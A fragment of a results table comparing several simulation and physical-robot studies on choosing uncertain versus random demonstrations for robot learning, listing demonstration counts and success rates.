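| Zurbrügg and colleagues, simulation | Uncertain clips, whole failed runs or ordinary demonstrations | 150 demonstrations in total | Not measured | Not measured | Clips beat ordinary demonstrations in five of six tests and whole runs in two, with one tie |
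| Römer and colleagues, simulation | Uncertain or random tasks and starting positions | Number of demonstrations | Not measured | Not measured | Success 8 to 13 points higher than random in the three tests above |
| Römer and colleagues, physical robot | Uncertain, random or other selection | 150 demonstrations | Not measured | Not measured | 47% success, 8 to 25 points above the alternatives |
| Keller and colleagues, simulation | Uncertain or random tasks and starting positions | 75 requests, but not new demonstrations | Not measured | Not measured | 65.7% against 54.7% success |
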